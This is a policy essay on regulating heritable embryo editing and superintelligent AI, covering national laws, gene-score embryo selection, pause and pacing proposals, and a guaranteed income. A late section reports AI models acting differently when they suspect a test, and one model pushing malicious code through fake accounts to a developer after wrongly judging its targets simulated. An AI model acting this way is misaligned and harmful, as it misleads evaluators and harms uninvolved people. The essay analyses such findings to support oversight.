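European governments dealt with the question before anyone could edit an embryo. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which opened for signature in 1997, allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or therapy, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. It therefore rules out editing embryos to cure disease as well as to enhance them. The convention binds about thirty states, but not the United States, Britain, China or South Africa.

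In their article *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), Annas, Andrews and Rosario Isasi drafted a worldwide treaty that would require states to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one that carries deliberate heritable changes. The treaty would put a very heavy burden of proof on supporters of editing, who would have to persuade many governments to amend it. No group of governments has adopted the draft.

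In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. This was a poor reason to take the risk, since clinics could already prevent an infected father from passing the virus to his child. An excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society says China's rules on gene editing were ill defined at the time. A court convicted He Jiankui of "illegal medical practice" under a broad statute and sentenced him to three years in prison. The scientist at first expressed regret, but *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (Stein, 2025) reports that he has vowed to return to the work since his release. His case is evidence against relying on the judgment of individual scientists, and against vague laws, which punished him only after the children were born.

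In May 2025 three organisations that support gene and cell therapy, including the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. In an editorial quoted by Undark, they estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". They have an interest in protecting their own treatments from scandal, since these edit patients' cells without affecting descendants. But they know the technology well and have no general objection to gene editing, so their caution carries more weight than a campaigner's.

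A moratorium makes sense when the tests are likely to improve and few people lose by waiting. Both conditions hold fairly well here. The weakness is the fixed ten-year term. If researchers learn to check every cell within five years, families will wait another five for nothing, and if researchers still can't do it after ten, the moratorium will end too soon. Ending the moratorium when tests reach a stated standard would avoid both problems, though somebody would have to set the standard. In a viewpoint for the medical journal *JAMA*, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

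The problem of when to regulate a new technology is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a society can still change the technology's course but knows too little about it to choose well. Later it knows more, but the technology has spread and is hard to change. Boy Vijlbrief, a Dutch medical ethicist whom Undark interviewed, thinks embryo editing may soon reach a point where people know enough to decide and can still act on the decision.

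### The companies

Several start-ups announced in 2025 that they would work on editing embryos. Two of them, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, had closed by the spring of 2026. An article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society dates Bootstrap Bio's closure to late 2025 and cites money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, launched Origin Genomics in March 2026. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company is testing its gene-repair method on cells and wants to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

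Preventive is the best-funded company, and its founder says he has raised $30 million. Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025) calls this the largest known investment in the field. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, the company denies this and says it does only pre-clinical research.

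Both surviving companies say that they want to prevent disease. Tie was less definite when Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* asked whether she would always oppose enhancement. She answered that "right now, the technology is not ready for that" and spoke of her strong gut reaction. A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a technique that a dozen American couples a year might need will have a financial reason to look for more customers. That does not prove bad faith, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on the company's present intentions.

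### Choosing embryos by gene scores

Parents can already buy a milder form of genetic choice that involves no editing. A clinic makes several embryos by IVF, a company scores each one by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, and the parents choose which embryo to implant based on the scores. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticises a $5,999 service from Nucleus Genomics that covers intelligence, longevity, body mass index and left-handedness.

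The likely gain from choosing among embryos is small. For a trait with standard deviation *s*, the best-scoring of *n* embryos should exceed the average one by about *e* × *s* × √(*r*²/2). Here *r*² is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts, and *e* is how far the best of *n* random draws usually lies above the mean, which is 1.16 standard deviations for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The formula halves *r*² because siblings vary less in their genes than unrelated people do. For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, a score that predicts 5 per cent of the variation gives a gain of about 2.8 points when choosing among five embryos and 3.7 among ten. If the score predicted 20 per cent, choosing among five would gain about 5.5 points.

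Ehud Karavani and colleagues reached similar figures in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), estimating average gains of about 2.5 IQ points and 2.5 centimetres of height. They also studied large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest. The estimated gains are based on the genes of people who were not selected as embryos, and no study has yet followed selected embryos to adulthood and measured their intelligence. Scores may also predict differences within a family less well than the formula implies, because they partly reflect the effect of growing up in a richer or better-educated home, which all of a couple's embryos would share.

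Gains of this size are a weak basis for Lee Silver's forecast of two human species and a weak reason to undergo IVF. But they could grow as scores improve, and selection carries no risk of faulty edits, so if a government regulates only editing, parents may pursue enhancement by selection instead. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, while American law sets no comparable limit.

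### The law in late 2026

None of the four countries clearly permits anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but their laws differ in how firmly they forbid it.

| Country | Editing embryos in the laboratory | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal with private money; no federal funding | Blocked by a condition that Congress renews each year |
| Britain | Legal with a licence, up to 14 days | A crime under a permanent statute |
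| China | Legal within ethical guidelines, up to 14 days | A crime since March 2021 |
| South Africa | Legal with official permission, up to 14 days | Probably illegal, but the statute is ambiguous |

The American ban works indirectly, through a short clause in Congress's yearly spending laws. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen explains in a report carried by Jewish World Review that companies need the FDA's permission to test new treatments on people, and that the agency may not accept applications that involve editing embryos. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the clause in the 2027 spending bill that the House passed on 4 June 2026. The clause forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving such an application and prevents one from taking effect.

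That bill has not become law. The 2026 act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), funded the FDA until 30 September 2026. A stopgap law has applied since then, and a date quoted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) suggests that it runs until 11 December. Stopgap laws normally carry forward the previous year's conditions, so the ban continues for now, but it would lapse if Congress left the clause out even once.

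This nearly happened in 2019. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House panel responsible, removed the clause from a draft and then accepted its return. He had come to see it as a safeguard until the committees that write permanent law acted, which they have not yet done. Nita Lowey, another senior Democrat, complained that it made the FDA refuse every application regardless of merit. Even without the clause, the FDA would have to be satisfied about safety. In Stanford FSI's *A Q&A with Hank Greeley*, Greely does not expect the clause to be dropped or the FDA to be satisfied soon.

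Tie hopes to avoid the federal ban by using state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to some unapproved treatments. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* calls this an end-run around federal law. Legislators wrote these laws for people who are already ill, so a court might well refuse to apply them to an embryo in a dish.

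Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act lets doctors place only "permitted" embryos in a woman, which excludes any with edited genes. Parliament made one exception in 2015, after years of public consultation and scientific review. Clinics may replace faulty mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, but must apply for permission for each patient. This is a useful precedent for people who want licensing, because Parliament moved from a ban to a narrow permission as the evidence improved.

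After He's conviction, China amended its criminal law so that anyone who implants an edited embryo can go to prison, for up to seven years in the most serious cases. South Africa's National Health Act of 2003 forbids manipulating the genes of embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being", and lawyers disagree about whether it allows manipulation for other purposes. In 2024 the country's national research guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, which some bioethicists read as permission. Guidelines can't override a statute, so a scientist who relied on them would be taking a considerable legal risk.

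Other countries are becoming stricter. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 to prevent the birth of babies whose genes have been edited to suit their parents' preferences. A company that wants to avoid such a law can still look for a country without one, as Berry suggested at the Berkeley meeting.

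### What each position would conclude

A bioconservative would want a permanent criminal law and would consider the American clause far too fragile. How far the evidence could change this view depends on the reason for it. To someone who thinks designing a child is wrong in itself, it does not matter whether a clinic can check five cells or all of them. Habermas's objection about authorship allows an exception for extreme evils, so he could accept editing for a couple whose embryos would all have a fatal disease, if the law could restrict clinics to such cases. Evidence that clinics soon moved on to other traits would give him a reason to withdraw the exception. Fukuyama would have less reason to fear hereditary classes if the gains from editing and selection stayed as small as they are now, and much more if they reached 20 or 30 IQ points.

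A technoprogressive would agree that nobody should start such a pregnancy yet, because the tests are too poor. But a law that stops the FDA from reading an application removes a reason to produce the evidence. A technoprogressive would prefer to license editing under a published standard for detecting bad edits, offer it first to couples who cannot use screening, and pay for it through public insurance. Enhancement would have to wait longer, until everyone could get it. If it were proved that mosaics will always escape detection, a technoprogressive would support an indefinite ban, unless editing became so accurate that mosaics hardly ever occurred.

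A technoprogressive also needs public consent, which is harder to establish than the companies' backers suggest. Berry cited a Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, and Brian Armstrong, an investor in Preventive, has cited similar Pew results. But Undark points out that in the survey Berry cited, majorities in 16 of the 20 countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

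A state pursuing techno-development would judge embryo editing by what it adds to national strength. Steve Fuller has argued for a government that goes furthest in this direction. Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* describes critics of precaution who would make promoting humanity, instead of protecting it, the goal of government. On present evidence, even such a government has little to gain from embryo editing. A few extra IQ points would take twenty years to reach the workforce, while a scandal could immediately damage a profitable industry in ordinary gene therapy. China allows laboratory research but punishes implanting an edited embryo with prison, which fits this reasoning well, though its leaders may also have moral objections. Large, reliable gains could change the calculation. So could a rival that began producing edited children, because officials who treat technology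 as a race would then have to decide whether they could risk waiting for better tests.

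## Arguments from dignity and from danger for limiting AI

Like opponents of embryo editing, people who want to limit advanced AI disagree about whether better safety tests would ever justify lifting the limits. Some fear that people will lose control of AI. Others think people would lose something worth keeping even if they stayed in control. Many people make both arguments, but the two support different laws, and only the first stops applying once AI is safe.

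### Two arguments and a question that separates them

The argument from danger goes like this:

1. A superintelligence that pursued the wrong goals could overpower anyone who tried to correct it.
2. Nobody could undo such a failure.
3. Nobody can yet verify that people would stay in control of a superintelligence.
4. People should not take an irreversible risk of this size without that verification.
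5. So nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

The argument from dignity has different premises:

1. Some human roles and limits are worth keeping for their own sake. Candidates include governing ourselves, bringing up our own children, doing work that others need, and growing old.
2. A superintelligence would take over these roles or remove these limits even if it did exactly what people asked.
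3. Better health and greater wealth would not fully make up for the loss.
4. So people should restrain AI even if it is safe.

One way to tell which argument someone relies on is to ask whether they would accept a superintelligence that engineers had shown to be safe. Someone who argues only from danger has to accept it, because the third premise would then be false, while someone who argues from dignity can still reject it.

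For this question, a safe AI system is one that people can control and that nobody can use to dominate everyone else. Alignment, the engineers' term for making an AI system reliably do what people want, is not enough, because a dictator with a perfectly aligned superintelligence might stay in power for good. The broader standard is much harder to meet than obedience alone, but a person who insists on it is still worried about harm and could in principle be satisfied.

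A legislature persuaded by the argument from danger would cap what AI systems can do, leave weak systems alone, and say what evidence would justify lifting the cap. One persuaded by the argument from dignity would reserve certain tasks for people, perhaps judging criminals or teaching small children, and would have no reason to set an end date. Its laws might also cover AI too weak to be affected by a cap on computing power, such as a chatbot that takes the place of a child's friends.

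The fourth premise of the argument from danger resembles the strong precautionary principle, but it is easier to defend because it covers only irreversible disasters. Its drawback is that it delays the technology's benefits. If a superintelligence would have cured cancer, people will die of cancer while engineers look for a way to verify that the system is safe. Someone who accepts the premise must think that the chance of disaster outweighs those deaths, which requires at least a rough estimate of that chance.

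The argument from dignity is weakest in its second premise. Computers have played better chess than any human since the 1990s, and people still play. But people play chess for its own sake, while a hospital employs surgeons because patients need operations, and it may stop employing them once machines operate better. The premise is therefore more plausible for paid work and government than for family life or games.

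Bostrom's objection to bans on enhancement, that a liberal state should not impose one view of the good life, has less force against limits on AI. A person can improve her own memory without altering anyone else's, but a company that builds a superintelligence changes the world for everyone, including people who want nothing to do with it. Leaving the choice to the company would therefore also impose one group's view on everyone else.

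### Pope Leo XIV on human limits

The most prominent argument from dignity is in *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo reportedly took his name from Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* dealt with capital and labour after the Industrial Revolution.

*Magnifica Humanitas* discusses slowing AI down, alignment and "disarming" AI, which also concern people who argue from danger. It then takes a bioconservative position on transhumanism, defending human limits against it. In Catholic teaching, people receive their nature from God, so it is wrong to treat its limits as faults for engineers to remove, even if the engineering is proved safe.

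Leo had introduced these ideas in several addresses in 2025. Swanson and Richards (2026), in *Technology and the Human Person*, quote him saying that what matters is not merely what AI can do but "who we are becoming through the technologies we build". He also urged young people not to let the algorithm write their story and to "be the authors yourselves". This is close to Habermas's demand that people be able to see themselves as authors of their own lives, and a reader can accept it without believing in God. The argument applies even to a safe machine. An adviser that was always right would be harder to ignore than one that sometimes made mistakes, and people who always followed it would gradually stop deciding things for themselves.

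The encyclical's politics are much closer to those of the technoprogressives. It calls for regulation "capable of upholding justice" and for curbs on the distorting effects of technological power, and its demands about power, data and access resemble Carrico's condition that everyone with a stake should get a fair share of the benefits. Carrico and Leo could both support a law against a few companies owning the most powerful AI systems. They would disagree about what adults may do to themselves, since Carrico would let an informed adult try to exceed human limits. Leo's reasons for defending human nature are religious, so he isn't a left bioconservative either, although his economic demands might suggest it.

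A safe superintelligence that served everyone would satisfy Leo's demands about power but not his defence of human limits. Catholics need not refuse every use of such a machine, since the Church accepts medicine and John Paul II called technology "undoubtedly man's ally". A Catholic could welcome a machine that found a cure for malaria and still object to one that took over people's judgment or was expected to abolish death. The encyclical is therefore a better guide to the purposes AI should serve than to how capable it should be allowed to become.

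### A conservative paper that rejects a pause

Swanson and Richards wrote their paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, which published it in June 2026. They share much of Leo's view of human nature. Like many bioconservatives, they fear that gene editing could start "a eugenic arms race for perfect babies", and they object to IVF as American clinics practise it because it destroys embryos. They also reject the prediction that machines will do nearly all the work while governments pay everyone an income. They write that such a future "would almost certainly be dystopian" because meaningful work matters so much to human happiness. This is an argument from dignity, since it would hold even if the machines were safe and everyone were rich.

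Yet they reject a pause in AI development because they think America must stay ahead of its adversaries. They also warn that conflicting state laws would destroy the country's competitive edge. They quote Leo's remark that "the issue is not limited to regulation" to support caution about legislation. But in the sentence before it, which they also quote, Leo says that adequate regulation is necessary. They accept that some regulation makes sense, and their worry that a bad law can easily do harm is reasonable, but it isn't the worry Leo was expressing.

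Swanson and Richards also apply different burdens of proof to biology and AI. They praise Americans for insisting on "more rigorous proof" that new medicines bring more benefit than risk, but for AI they advise trust in human ingenuity "despite the rising chorus of doom". Competition with China might explain the difference, but China could also make the "super soldiers" that they don't want anyone to create. And if the race they want America to win leads to a world without work, they offer no way to stop before reaching it. Their paper is meant to describe the landscape before recommending laws, so they may address this later, but a government that took their advice now could not protect what they most want to keep.

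Their classification of opinion about AI is more useful. They distinguish three axes and say that few of them follow the usual division between left and right:

- **Pace.** "Deflationists" think recent advances are incremental and overhyped, while "inflationists" think they are revolutionary.
- **Value.** Transhumanists hope to leave their mortal bodies behind, while "Neo-Luddites" regard new technology as almost entirely harmful.
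- **Safety.** Effective altruists, whom the paper describes as mostly "secular doomers", want aggressive intervention to prevent a catastrophe. Accelerationists think that the benefits far outweigh the risks.

They put most Americans in a "muddled middle" and recommend a moderate position on every axis. The classification is not based on a survey, but it is consistent with polling evidence that views on enhancement and AI do not fall along a single axis. The value axis roughly matches the argument from dignity, and the safety axis matches the argument from danger. Separating these two axes explains how a transhumanist can fear superintelligence and how a religious conservative can want to build AI faster.

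The axes fit more people than the labels at their ends do. Leo wants slower development but is not a secular doomer, and Buterin would restrain AI in an emergency but accelerate many other technologies. The value axis also combines two questions: whether new technology does more good than harm, and whether people should try to exceed human limits. It therefore has no clear place for someone who loves new technology but wants human beings to remain as they are.

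### Prohibition until further notice

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the dangers of AI, wants governments to prevent superintelligence altogether for now. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger comes from a combination of three properties:

- autonomy, the ability to act without supervision
- generality, the ability to do many kinds of task
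- intelligence, or competence at those tasks

He would prohibit systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three. He welcomes "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them, such as a program that designs drugs brilliantly but can do nothing else. In early 2025 he thought autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. By December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, described systems that work through long tasks "with growing autonomy", so fewer and fewer general-purpose systems count as tools in his sense.

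To enforce the prohibition, Aguirre would have governments track the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and set hard caps on both. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The most capable systems would need proof of safety before anyone built or released them. He considers this practical because only a few companies make the specialised chips, and limits could be built into the chips themselves.

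Most of his argument concerns danger. Some of the harms he lists would remain even if engineers solved alignment. For example, a few companies could absorb most of the economy, or a country might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. He also makes an argument that sounds more like one from dignity. He writes that a superintelligence would be a second species, and that even if it treated people well, "the future would belong to it, not us."

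His essay allows that humanity may one day choose to build superintelligent systems that are less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors", provided that it first acquires the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, and decides as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that such AI would be "inherently uncontrollable". If that is literally true, no research could make it controllable, and the prohibition would be permanent. Perhaps he means that people would have to trust their benefactors instead of controlling them. But checking that an off switch works is easier than establishing that a being much cleverer than its examiners will stay benevolent, so the evidence he requires may take a very long time to obtain.

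In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Within days more than 30,000 people had signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

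The first condition comes from the argument from danger. The second doesn't depend on either argument. It lets the public refuse a safe superintelligence for any reason, including a wish to go on governing themselves, or accept one that Leo would think degrading. Bioconservatives and technoprogressives can therefore sign the same text. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or that the public had agreed, and these signatories would probably quarrel over both.

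Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) replies to the statement from a transhumanist point of view. It makes three practical objections:

1. An earlier open letter from the same institute, which in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, had no effect. Investors and armies now have too much at stake to stop.
2. If Western countries did stop, research would move to China, rogue states and criminal gangs. "If ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it", where ASI means artificial superintelligence.
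3. The only protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one.

The first objection is right that a petition alone achieves little, but it applies less to a law. The second has some force for China, which could take the lead if it did not join a Western ban. It is unconvincing about criminals, who would need the enormous sums and scarce chips that the largest companies now use. The third holds only if someone can build a superintelligence and know that it is good. The people who signed the statement deny this, and if they are right, a hurried attempt to build a good one may produce a bad one.

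The essay also gives a different kind of reason to oppose any ban. Its writer is among those who think that "giving birth to our superintelligent mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, and who must therefore oppose a ban of any kind. This reverses the argument from dignity. It depends on a view about which beings ought to exist, so evidence about safety has little bearing on it, and the writer concludes "full speed ahead, and the universe will provide." People who believe in human limits and people who believe in mind children cannot both get what they want, and neither group can ask to be left alone to pursue its aim privately, which is a good reason to require public consent.

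### Slowing down without stopping

Other proposals would let development continue at a slower pace. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that says these companies may be close to automating AI research. AI could then speed up its own development until nobody understood or controlled the resulting systems. Every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

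The letter calls for developing the means to slow AI development, but does not ask anyone to use them yet. Some signatories want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." But someone who thinks a slowdown will never be necessary can still support the letter, because having the means to slow down and not needing them is much better than needing them and not having them. This probably helped the letter win signatures from senior people at rival companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and several founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

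One of those founders, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has since made the most detailed proposals from inside the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that AI can be built safely. His position therefore rests entirely on danger, and he differs from Aguirre mainly in how he judges that danger.

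He proposes a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and submit to audits.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one with ever less human involvement.
5. Governments and industry pace the development of the most capable models.

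Amodei suggests a speed limit under which a company should wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it to help develop the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the speed limit in a computer model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require a wait of about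 174 days after every leading model. The true figure may be higher, since each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay with the 14-day wait but only 2.1 with the 60-day wait. These numbers depend on an uncertain forecast of how AI speeds up research, but they suggest that the proposed wait is too short for its purpose.

The AI Futures Project, the research group that built the model, thinks that Amodei underestimates the time needed. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so America could not slow down long enough alone. The group would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America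 would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

Axios' *First look* describes the group's proposed agreement, under which the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI companies would publish everything about their work except the models' weights, the numbers that make a trained system run. The group doesn't think anyone can prevent superintelligence permanently, and it wants societies to be ready when it comes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar demand in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

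Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that no slowdown is enough. He compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Since the driver cannot see the edge, he says, slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not help, and the driver ought to stop the car. He now thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85.

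A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so at 50 it is less than a third of what it is at 90. Slowing down would therefore save a driver who could see, say, forty metres ahead, but not one who could see only a metre. Amodei and Häggström disagree because Amodei believes that tests and evaluators can give enough warning of the edge, and Häggström believes that they can't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any attempt at argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

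Critics also ask whether an AI company should have a leading part in designing its own restraints. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell its shares to the public. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objected to Amodei's comparison of outside monitors with bank regulators. Banks obey regulators because governments can punish them severely, and nothing comparable stood behind the monitors. The November essay partly answers this by calling for legislation. That doesn't remove Karpf's suspicion that a company will ask for the laws that suit it, but a legislature can adopt a good proposal and set stricter penalties than its author would like.

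Congress may not act at all. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a report in the conservative magazine National Review, describes little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the prospects could improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

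The table shows what each source would restrict and what would persuade it to lift the restriction.

| Source | Restriction | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Slower development, curbs on technological power, respect for human limits | For human limits, no evidence of safety |
| Swanson and Richards | American safeguards, no pause | Safeguards for human dignity would stay |
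| Aguirre | Caps on computing power, no superintelligence | Understanding, capable institutions and a decision by humanity as a whole |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibition | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None yet, only the means to slow down | Does not arise |
| Amodei | Tests, evaluators and waiting periods | Evidence that faster development is safe |
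| AI Futures Project | A verified slowdown until 2040 | Time to solve the safety problems and prepare |
| Christiano | A pause | Much better alignment and security |

Nearly everyone who wants to ban, pause or pace superintelligence would accept it under some conditions, so they are not bioconservatives, even when they ask for stricter laws than bioconservatives do. A transhumanist who wants to live for a thousand years has good reason to join them. Leo can support the same slowdown, but if engineers solved the problem of control, most of his allies would want to go ahead and he would still object.

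### When a model suspects a test

Any proposal to lift a restriction after good test results depends on reliable tests. Technoprogressives who want regulators to license safe systems need such tests even more than supporters of prohibition do, because regulators who cannot tell safe systems from dangerous ones will license dangerous systems along with safe ones. Testing has recently become harder because AI models often detect that they are being tested.

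In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests of models that companies had not yet released. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Testers therefore had very few runs in which they could be confident of seeing how the model behaves when it hasn't considered whether it is being tested. The figure doesn't establish that the model was sure it was being tested, or that considering the possibility changed its behaviour.

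The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not it expects to be in a test. Awareness does no harm in an invariant system, just as an honest cashier who spots a hidden camera still gives the right change.

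Anthropic's own figures suggest that its model Mythos 5.2 sometimes behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Its researchers used tools that partly reveal a model's internal states, and a second AI model scored each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of conversations, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. If the model is more careful when it thinks it is being tested, its good results overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

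A calculation with invented figures shows how serious this could be. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, 10,000 test runs would produce about ten dangerous acts, and testers would almost certainly see at least one. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of runs, the expected number would fall to 0.4, and the chance of seeing any would fall to about 33 per cent. In the example of the trial that had to do better than a ban, catching so few of the harmful cases would not have been enough.

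The testers could make up for this by running 25 times as many tests, but only if suspicion arises at random, which it probably does not. A scenario that tempts a model to steal money or escape from its computer looks more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does, so suspicion is likely to be most common in the tests that matter most. Running the same scenario more often would not help if the model recognised it every time.

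Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

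A company can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying that the model knew it was a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. A regulator deciding whether to license a model would need to know which explanation is right.

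Developers can also monitor their systems, usually by having one AI model check another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "alignment is not solved" and that monitoring therefore matters more than ever, but finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

These findings strengthen the third premise of the argument from danger and weaken Amodei's case for slowing down instead of stopping, but they affect some of his proposals less than others. Evaluators who work inside a company can study how a model behaves in the company's ordinary business, where there is no staged test for it to recognise. A waiting period gives them more time to do so, and a cap on computing power doesn't depend on a model's behaviour. A regulator could also require companies to report separately how a model behaves when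 it suspects it is being tested and when it doesn't. Until the two sets of results agree, good test results are a poor reason to let a model help build its successor.

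## Public ownership of AI and a guaranteed income

If a superintelligence did most paid work, its owners would collect much of the income that other people now earn in wages, even if everyone agreed it was safe. To remedy this, technoprogressives want governments to guarantee everyone an income, and to either take the most powerful AI models into public ownership or regulate them as they regulate electricity companies.

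### The programme from 2005 to 2025

Carrico's 2005 argument on Amor Mundi for a basic income is mainly about power at work. Workers who cannot afford to quit have to put up with bad employers. If the state paid every citizen enough to live on for life, they could leave, and employers who wanted to keep them would have to offer better terms. Carrico adds that the income would help people resist technological changes that only elites want, and would offset automation's concentration of wealth in a few hands. He expects many people to go on working for profit, and more to volunteer for projects they find important or satisfying.

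The Technoprogressive Declaration, which Hughes and others issued in Paris in 2014, predicts that AI, robotics and other technologies will "increasingly destroy more jobs than they create" while people live longer. It therefore calls for guaranteed income, health care and lifelong access to education for everyone, and for freeing people from "the necessity of the toil of work". Unlike Carrico's argument, which would hold even if everyone had a job, this one depends on the forecast of job losses.

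Hughes reprinted the Declaration in 2025 in IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, along with a more detailed programme he was developing with the political consultant Eli Zupnick. He proposes a basic income that starts small and grows, together with job training, large public works and more say for workers over automation. He also argues that language models depend on the collective labour of billions of people, who deserve some control over the models and a share of the profits.

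Hughes calls the European Union's rules on AI "a good start". The rules ban a few uses, set conditions for risky ones and require developers of the most capable models to assess their dangers. They do not cover who owns the models or who gets the profits, so Hughes would add experiments with public ownership or public-utility status for the most powerful models.

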